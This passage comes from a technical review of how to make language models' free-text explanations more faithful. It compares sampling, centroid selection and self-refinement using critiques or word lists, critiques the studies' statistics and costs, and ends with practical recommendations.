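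Claude's accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible for 100 problems, because each problem is worth one percentage point. With 100 problems or fewer, only 26 out of 35, 52 out of 70 and 55 out of 74 round to this figure. That suggests missing runs, but the results tables do not report any. The table that divides problems by difficulty gives yet another result, 74 out of 100, because Claude starts with 78 correct answers, then loses 18 and gains 14 with 20 chains.

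Other details raise similar doubts. The confidence interval for Claude's score with one chain runs from 0.23 to 0.31, but an interval based on 100 yes-or-no outcomes should be more than twice as wide. The study reports about 10,400 requests to the models. The chains alone would require 10,400 (four models, 100 problems and 26 chains each), which leaves none for the direct answers. The accuracies are also surprisingly low. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78%, and the much older PaLM-540B scored almost as high with voting, so the program may have misread some answers. A misread answer would also affect the faithfulness score, because the program would compare it with the direct answer.

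A corrected version of the experiment would still not test combined explanations. Mehta combines the answers by voting and scores the chains one at a time, without scoring any selected or merged explanation. To find out whether combining helps, the study would have to score the one explanation a reader receives and compare its score with that of a random chain from the same set.

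## Sampling compared with refinement

Wang and Atanasova propose refinement, in which a model revises its explanation in response to feedback. They compared a refined explanation with one selected from independent samples, scoring the one explanation a reader would receive from each method. Theirs appears to be the only study so far that directly compares the two approaches on free-text explanations.

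### The experiment

The study covers four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Falcon3, Llama 3.1, Mistral v0.3 and Qwen2.5. The questions come from ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI, the three datasets that Siegel and colleagues also used. Wang and Atanasova took 1,000 inputs from each and had GPT-4o write 20 altered versions of every input. Each version adds one word, either a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb.

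The models answered first and gave their reasons afterwards, so no explanation procedure could change the answer. The extra word changed the answer in 22,815 of the 240,000 combinations of model and altered input, or about 9.5%. The unfaithfulness rates come from the explanations of these changed answers.

Wang and Atanasova compared these procedures:

- The model writes one explanation, always taking the most likely token.
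- The model writes 20 explanations at a temperature of 1.0, and centroid selection returns one of them.
- The model writes one explanation, criticises it and rewrites it, for three rounds.
- The model writes one explanation and rewrites it three times with the help of a list of five important input words.

The critique prompt asks whether the explanation accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning and what is missing, unclear or incorrect. If the model finds nothing to improve, it repeats the explanation unchanged. Otherwise it writes a new version, which it criticises in the next round.

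The word lists come from three sources. In the simplest version, the model itself ranks the words of the input by how much they influenced its choice. The other two versions calculate the ranking from the run that produced the answer. If $a_{ij}$ is the estimated influence of input token $i$ on answer token $j$, the score of a word $w$ is

$$s(w) = \sum_{i \in w} \sum_{j} |a_{ij}|$$

One version takes the influences from the model's attention weights, which determine how much information each token draws from earlier ones. The other uses integrated gradients, a method that moves the input step by step from a neutral starting point to its real value and adds up the effects on the answer. Both take absolute values, so words that counted equally strongly for and against the answer rank the same, and the list doesn't show which is which.

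The procedures can treat the same omission differently, as an example from Atanasova and colleagues shows. A model judged that one sentence about a ragged costume implied another, because "A ragged costume is a disheveled outfit." After the researchers inserted the word "semi-formal", the model changed its answer to neutral and explained that not all ragged costumes are dishevelled, without mentioning the inserted word. With centroid selection, the final explanation would include "semi-formal" only if the most typical of 20 samples did. With a written critique, the model would add the word only if it recognised that it was missing. With a word list that contained "semi-formal", the model would be instructed to work the word into its explanation.

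### Results

The table gives unfaithfulness rates after three rounds of refinement. Each figure is an average over the four models, and lower is better.

| Procedure | ComVE | ECQA | e-SNLI | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 70.7% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 54.81% |
| Centroid selection from 20 | 66.9% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 49.74% |
| Written critique | 61.9% | 43.3% | 37.6% | 47.58% |
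| Word list from the model | 51.2% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 37.23% |
| Word list from gradients | 50.6% | 30.0% | 28.4% | 36.30% |
| Word list from attention | 50.5% | 29.9% | 27.7% | 36.02% |

Sampling had a lower unfaithfulness rate than the single explanation in all 12 pairs of model and question set, but the reduction varied a lot. For Llama, it was 15.5 percentage points on e-SNLI and 1.1 points on ComVE.

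Sampling and written critique perform similarly. Critique did better in eight of the 12 pairs and sampling in four, and their averages on e-SNLI are almost identical. Which method does better also depends on the number of rounds. After a single round, critique's average rate was 50.64%, slightly worse than sampling's, and sampling did better in nine pairs.

The averages also give every pair the same weight, although the extra word changed only 392 answers for Falcon on ComVE but 3,058 for Qwen on e-SNLI. Counting every changed answer equally gives 49.4% for the single explanation, 44.0% for sampling, 42.7% for critique and 31.4% for the attention lists. Critique's lead over sampling is then 1.3 points, or about 300 of 22,815 explanations. This lead is less certain than the large total suggests, because many of the explanations concern altered versions of the same input. The published tables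 contain no confidence intervals.

The word lists' advantage is much too large for this to matter. The lists from attention and gradients beat sampling in every pair, and the model's own list beat it in every pair but one, Falcon on e-SNLI. Most of the improvement came early. With the attention list, the average rate fell by 16.3 points in the first round and by only 2.5 in the next two. With the model's own list, three pairs were worse after the third round than after the first.

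### What each procedure costs

The published algorithms also differ in how many texts the model must generate. Sampling needs 20 explanations. Three rounds of critique need seven texts (one initial explanation, three critiques and three rewrites). Three rounds with the model's own word list need five (one explanation, one list and three rewrites), because the list stays the same in every round. These counts exclude the original answer, which every procedure needs.

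| Procedure | Generated texts | Steps that must follow one another | Average unfaithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 1 | 1 | 54.81% |
| Centroid selection from 20 | 20 | 1 | 49.74% |
| Written critique, one round | 3 | 3 | 50.64% |
| Written critique, three rounds | 7 | 7 | 47.58% |
| Model's word list, one round | 3 | 2 | 39.01% |
| Model's word list, three rounds | 5 | 4 | 37.23% |
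| Attention list, one round | 2 | 2 | 38.48% |
| Attention list, three rounds | 4 | 4 | 36.02% |

Sampling generates the most text, but it can be faster than every procedure except the single explanation, because the 20 samples don't depend on one another. If every text takes two seconds and the computer can write all 20 at once, the samples are ready in about two seconds. Three rounds of critique take 14 seconds. The model's own list takes eight, since the model can write the list and the first explanation at the same time. If the computer has to write the samples one at a time, sampling is the slowest, at 40 seconds.

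The number of texts is only a rough guide to the number of tokens. Suppose that an explanation has 40 tokens and a critique 60. Twenty samples then contain 800 tokens, and three rounds of critique contain 340. The word list is longer than the five words finally used, because the model ranks all the words of the input before a program takes the top five. For an input of 25 words with eight tokens per line, the list alone has 200 tokens, and the whole procedure 360. The refinement prompts are also longer and change from round to round, whereas all 20 samples share one prompt, which many systems need to process only once.

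The two calculated lists have requirements that the table omits. Both need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide. With that access, reading off attention weights takes little computation. Integrated gradients required 500 steps for three of the models and 1,000 for Qwen, and the resulting lists did no better than the ones from attention.

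On average, one round with the model's own list therefore scored 10.7 points better than sampling did, and it used about a seventh as many texts. This does not settle the comparison, because the unfaithfulness rate is not a good measure of what the two procedures do.

### Why word lists suit this test

The test checks whether the explanation contains a particular word, and the list prompts the model to include certain words. A list can therefore lower the unfaithfulness rate even if it contains no information about what influenced the answer.

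A list of five words picked at random from an altered input of 25 words would include the inserted word 20% of the time. If the model added every listed word to its explanation and kept the mentions it already had, it would correct a fifth of the omissions. The unfaithfulness rate would fall from 54.81% to about 43.8%, which is lower than with either sampling or written critique. With inputs of 15 words, the rate would fall to about 36.5%, close to the result for the attention list.

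Real models won't include every word. The calculation shows how much of the improvement a random list might produce, not that the published lists were no better than chance. The study did not include a random list. When Wang and Atanasova lengthened the list from one word to nine, the unfaithfulness rate fell, with most of the improvement by the fifth word. A random list would show the same trend, because each additional word is another chance to include the inserted word.

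Checking for false mentions would help separate these possibilities. In 217,185 of the 240,000 cases, the inserted word left the answer unchanged. Explaining a few thousand of these cases would be enough to calculate phi, the measure from Siegel and colleagues that penalises false mentions.

There are two reasons to expect the lists to contain real information. The ranking doesn't depend on knowing which word GPT-4o had inserted, and the attention and gradients come from the run in which the model gave its answer. But Wang and Atanasova caution that attention may not consistently reflect importance and that integrated gradients depend on the choice of starting point.

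Even an accurate list of important words leaves out part of an explanation. Sun describes a fact-checking case in which the most important words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The list does not show that the verdict rests on finding the same name in both the claim and the evidence. An explanation could contain all three words but relate them wrongly, and the test would still count it as faithful if one of them was the inserted word.

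### Longer explanations after refinement

The model was prompted to write each explanation in two short sentences if possible, and to keep a similar length when rewriting. With every kind of feedback, the explanations still became longer from round to round as the unfaithfulness rate fell.

Length matters most when comparing sampling with written critique. Critique made the explanations much longer, while centroid selection returns one of the original samples, which the model wrote when asked for two short sentences. Since longer explanations mention more words, the extra length could explain all of critique's lead of about two points. It is less likely to explain the advantage of the word lists, which produced shorter texts than critique and much lower unfaithfulness rates.

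Comparing explanations of the same length would test this. If a single long explanation reached 47%, an instruction to write more would work as well as the critique.

### The missing comparisons

The procedures with word lists differ from sampling in two ways. They rewrite the explanation, and they use information that the sampling procedure never receives. The design has no way to separate the two effects, as this table of tested and untested combinations makes clear:

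| | One explanation | Selection from 20 | Merging of 20 | Three rounds of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word list | 54.81% | 49.74% | not tested | 47.58%, with written critique |
| Word list in the prompt | not tested | not tested | not tested | 36.02% to 37.23% |

The most useful additional test would be to generate a single explanation with the list already in the prompt. The model ranks the words using only the question and its answer, so the list doesn't depend on the first draft and is closer to extra input than to criticism. If an explanation written with the list from the start had an unfaithfulness rate of about 38%, drafting and revising would be unnecessary. Sampling 20 explanations with the list in the prompt would show whether selecting among them gives any further improvement.

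Merging could also do better than selection on this test, because a merged text that kept everything would pass if any of the 20 samples mentioned the inserted word. That would again reward length, but it means that 49.74% is the result of one way of choosing among samples, not a limit on how often at least one sample mentions the word.

The main results do not include a random sample at a temperature of 1.0 as a baseline, so sampling's gain of 5.07 points may come partly from the higher temperature.

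In a smaller experiment on 100 inputs per set, the unfaithfulness rate fell as the number of samples rose, with clear improvements up to 20. A temperature of 1.0 gave better results than lower ones, especially with many samples. At a fixed temperature, adding samples can improve the result only through the choice among them, so selection probably does contribute. How it contributes is less clear, because centroid selection has no step that identifies influential words. The text closest to all the others may simply cover more of their content, which would also make it longer.

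Wang and Atanasova argue that the model is best placed to judge its own explanations because only it has access to its internal reasoning. But asking it for a written critique of whether an explanation reflected its reasoning helped little, while asking it to rank the input words worked almost as well as reading its attention weights. Either the model can identify influential words more easily than it can judge a finished text, or its ranking happens to suit the test. Trying a random list of words would also help to decide between these possibilities.

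There seems to be no independent replication yet, and all four models are small by current standards. Wang and Atanasova note that larger models may respond differently and that the method may not work for chains of thought.

### Why sampling does better on answers

Refinement has been studied for longer on answers than on explanations. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own output. Wang and Atanasova built their method on it. Early studies usually compared the revised output with the first draft. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) argues that this is unfair, because three rounds of criticism take seven calls to the model, and using more computing power is known to help on its own.

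The paper therefore compares refinement with answer voting at equal compute. Voting works with any number of chains, so it gives a curve of accuracy against compute. Another method is worth using only if its accuracy lies above that curve. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and Reflexion, a related method, performed worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

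Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Deep, Think Fast*, reached a similar result with larger models on difficult mathematics and science questions. In their revision procedure, they prompt the model to find every flaw in its solution and then rewrite it, and a model also scores the versions. For two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, almost every alternative to voting did worse, including repeated revision. But for Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, both repeated revision and a combination of parallel samples with revision beat voting on all its tasks.

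These results are less certain for revision than for voting. Wang, Zhu and colleagues drew 100 chains per question from reasoning models and 256 from the others, but ran the revision procedures only once because of their cost. They warn that the revision results may be volatile, and one of the question sets has only 30 problems. The 2026 version of *Think Deep, Think Fast* still concludes that voting consistently beats revision in reasoning models.

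Sampling usually produces better answers than refinement with the same amount of compute. In Wang and Atanasova's experiment on explanations, however, critique scored slightly better than sampling while using about a third as many texts. The results may differ because explanations are scored differently from answers, but sampling and critique also work differently when applied to explanations.

Voting works when samples make different mistakes, but samples often omit the same things. If most samples leave out "semi-formal", centroid selection tends to pick one that leaves it out too, because it favours typical texts. One of the main risks of refinement is that a model revising a solution will abandon a correct answer. That risk is absent when the model revises a post-hoc explanation, because the answer is already fixed.

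Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared solutions to the same question and found that reasoning models' correct solutions tended to be shorter than their incorrect ones, whereas longer explanations tend to score better on the counterfactual test. A procedure that lengthens its output therefore has an advantage on the counterfactual test that it lacks in studies of answer correctness.

### Refinement with other kinds of feedback

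Other studies have refined explanations, or similar texts, with feedback from outside the model that wrote them. In *Cross-Refine* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), one model writes and revises the explanation, and another criticises it and suggests changes. According to Wang and Atanasova, that study evaluated explanation quality mainly with automatic measures and relied on human judgement for faithfulness. Human judges can assess only plausibility, and a second model acting as critic has the same limitation. It can point out a weak argument, but it has no special knowledge of why the first model chose its answer.

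Feedback can instead come from changing the input and observing what happens. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines such tests with repeated optimisation of the explanation and reports better results than strong self-explanation baselines. The tests provide evidence about the model's behaviour that resampling from one prompt cannot. The final explanation needs a different test from the one that guided the revisions, because a good score on the same test may show only that the procedure successfully optimised for it.

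*iFlip* (2026) refines counterfactual examples, which are inputs edited to change a model's answer. Success has a clear test, which is to run the model on the edited input and see whether its answer changes. The success rate rose by a smaller amount with each round of refinement, but five rounds did much better than a single attempt. For one kind of edit, fewer than 30% of first attempts succeeded.

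But a single attempt is a weak comparison here too. If each independent attempt had a 30% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time, and the same test would identify it. The real figure would be lower because some inputs are harder than others. Revising one attempt with feedback is justified only if it succeeds more often than five independent attempts would.

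Sampling and refinement can also work together. *XAI-Refine* (2026) explains a model that estimates brain age. It combines explanatory claims from several runs, removes those that fail a faithfulness check, and then revises the explanation in light of published research. The study finalized the claims before testing them on new subjects and on independently trained models.

Combining runs substantially improved both the share of claims that these tests confirmed and the claims' faithfulness when the researchers altered the input. The additional filter removed three claims and raised the two scores to 0.65 and 0.85. The evidence for the later revision step is weaker because it comes from one reviewer's audit of 37 records. The claims describe a separate prediction model, not a language model's own answer. Still, merging before filtering makes sense for language models too, because merging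 finds the claims that recur and a test on altered inputs then removes those that have no influence on the answer.

A model can also use extra computation to reason for longer before it explains itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested four levels of reasoning effort in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and measured whether each model's explanations helped another model predict its behaviour. Faithfulness rose slightly with effort for Claude but showed no relationship with effort for GPT-5.2. Across the study's commercial models, longer reasoning was associated with slightly less helpful explanations, though harder questions may cause both. More computation does not seem to improve explanations much unless it adds new information.

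### Choosing a procedure

The choice between sampling and refinement depends first on what the explanation is for. Refinement starts from one explanation of one answer, so it cannot show how often the model would have answered differently or how many chains relied on each reason. The auditor who wants to know why 12 of 20 chains favoured an interview needs all 20 chains. If the company already sampled them for a vote, selecting or merging explanations from them takes little extra computation.

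For a single answer that the model has already given, the choice between sampling and refinement may depend on speed. If a user is waiting and the system can run many requests at once, sampling adds almost no delay, and the final step of centroid selection takes little computation. The expected benefit is modest, a reduction of about five points in the unfaithfulness rate in the one available experiment. If requests must run one after another, that gain hardly justifies 20 samples.

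If the system can run two steps in a row, one round of refinement with a word list is the best-supported option on the available measure. Users of a commercial model can ask it to rank the input words, and those who run an open model can use attention weights. Before relying on either, they should try a random list of the same length on some of their own inputs and check how often the explanations mention words that made no difference. Putting the list in the first prompt is also worth trying, since it removes a step and may work just as well.

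Written critique without outside information is harder to recommend. One round requires generating three texts and did no better than sampling. Three rounds took seven steps and did better, but the longer explanations could account for the difference. Critique may still be useful for correcting unclear or contradictory wording, for example in a merged text.

When a wrong explanation would have serious consequences, it is better to use a large number of extra model calls to test changes to the input. With 20 extra calls, a company could remove the help desk, the certificate and the promotions from the applicant's résumé, separately and in combination, and run each version two or three times. The results would show which of these details the recommendation depends on, and the model could then revise its explanation to match the results.
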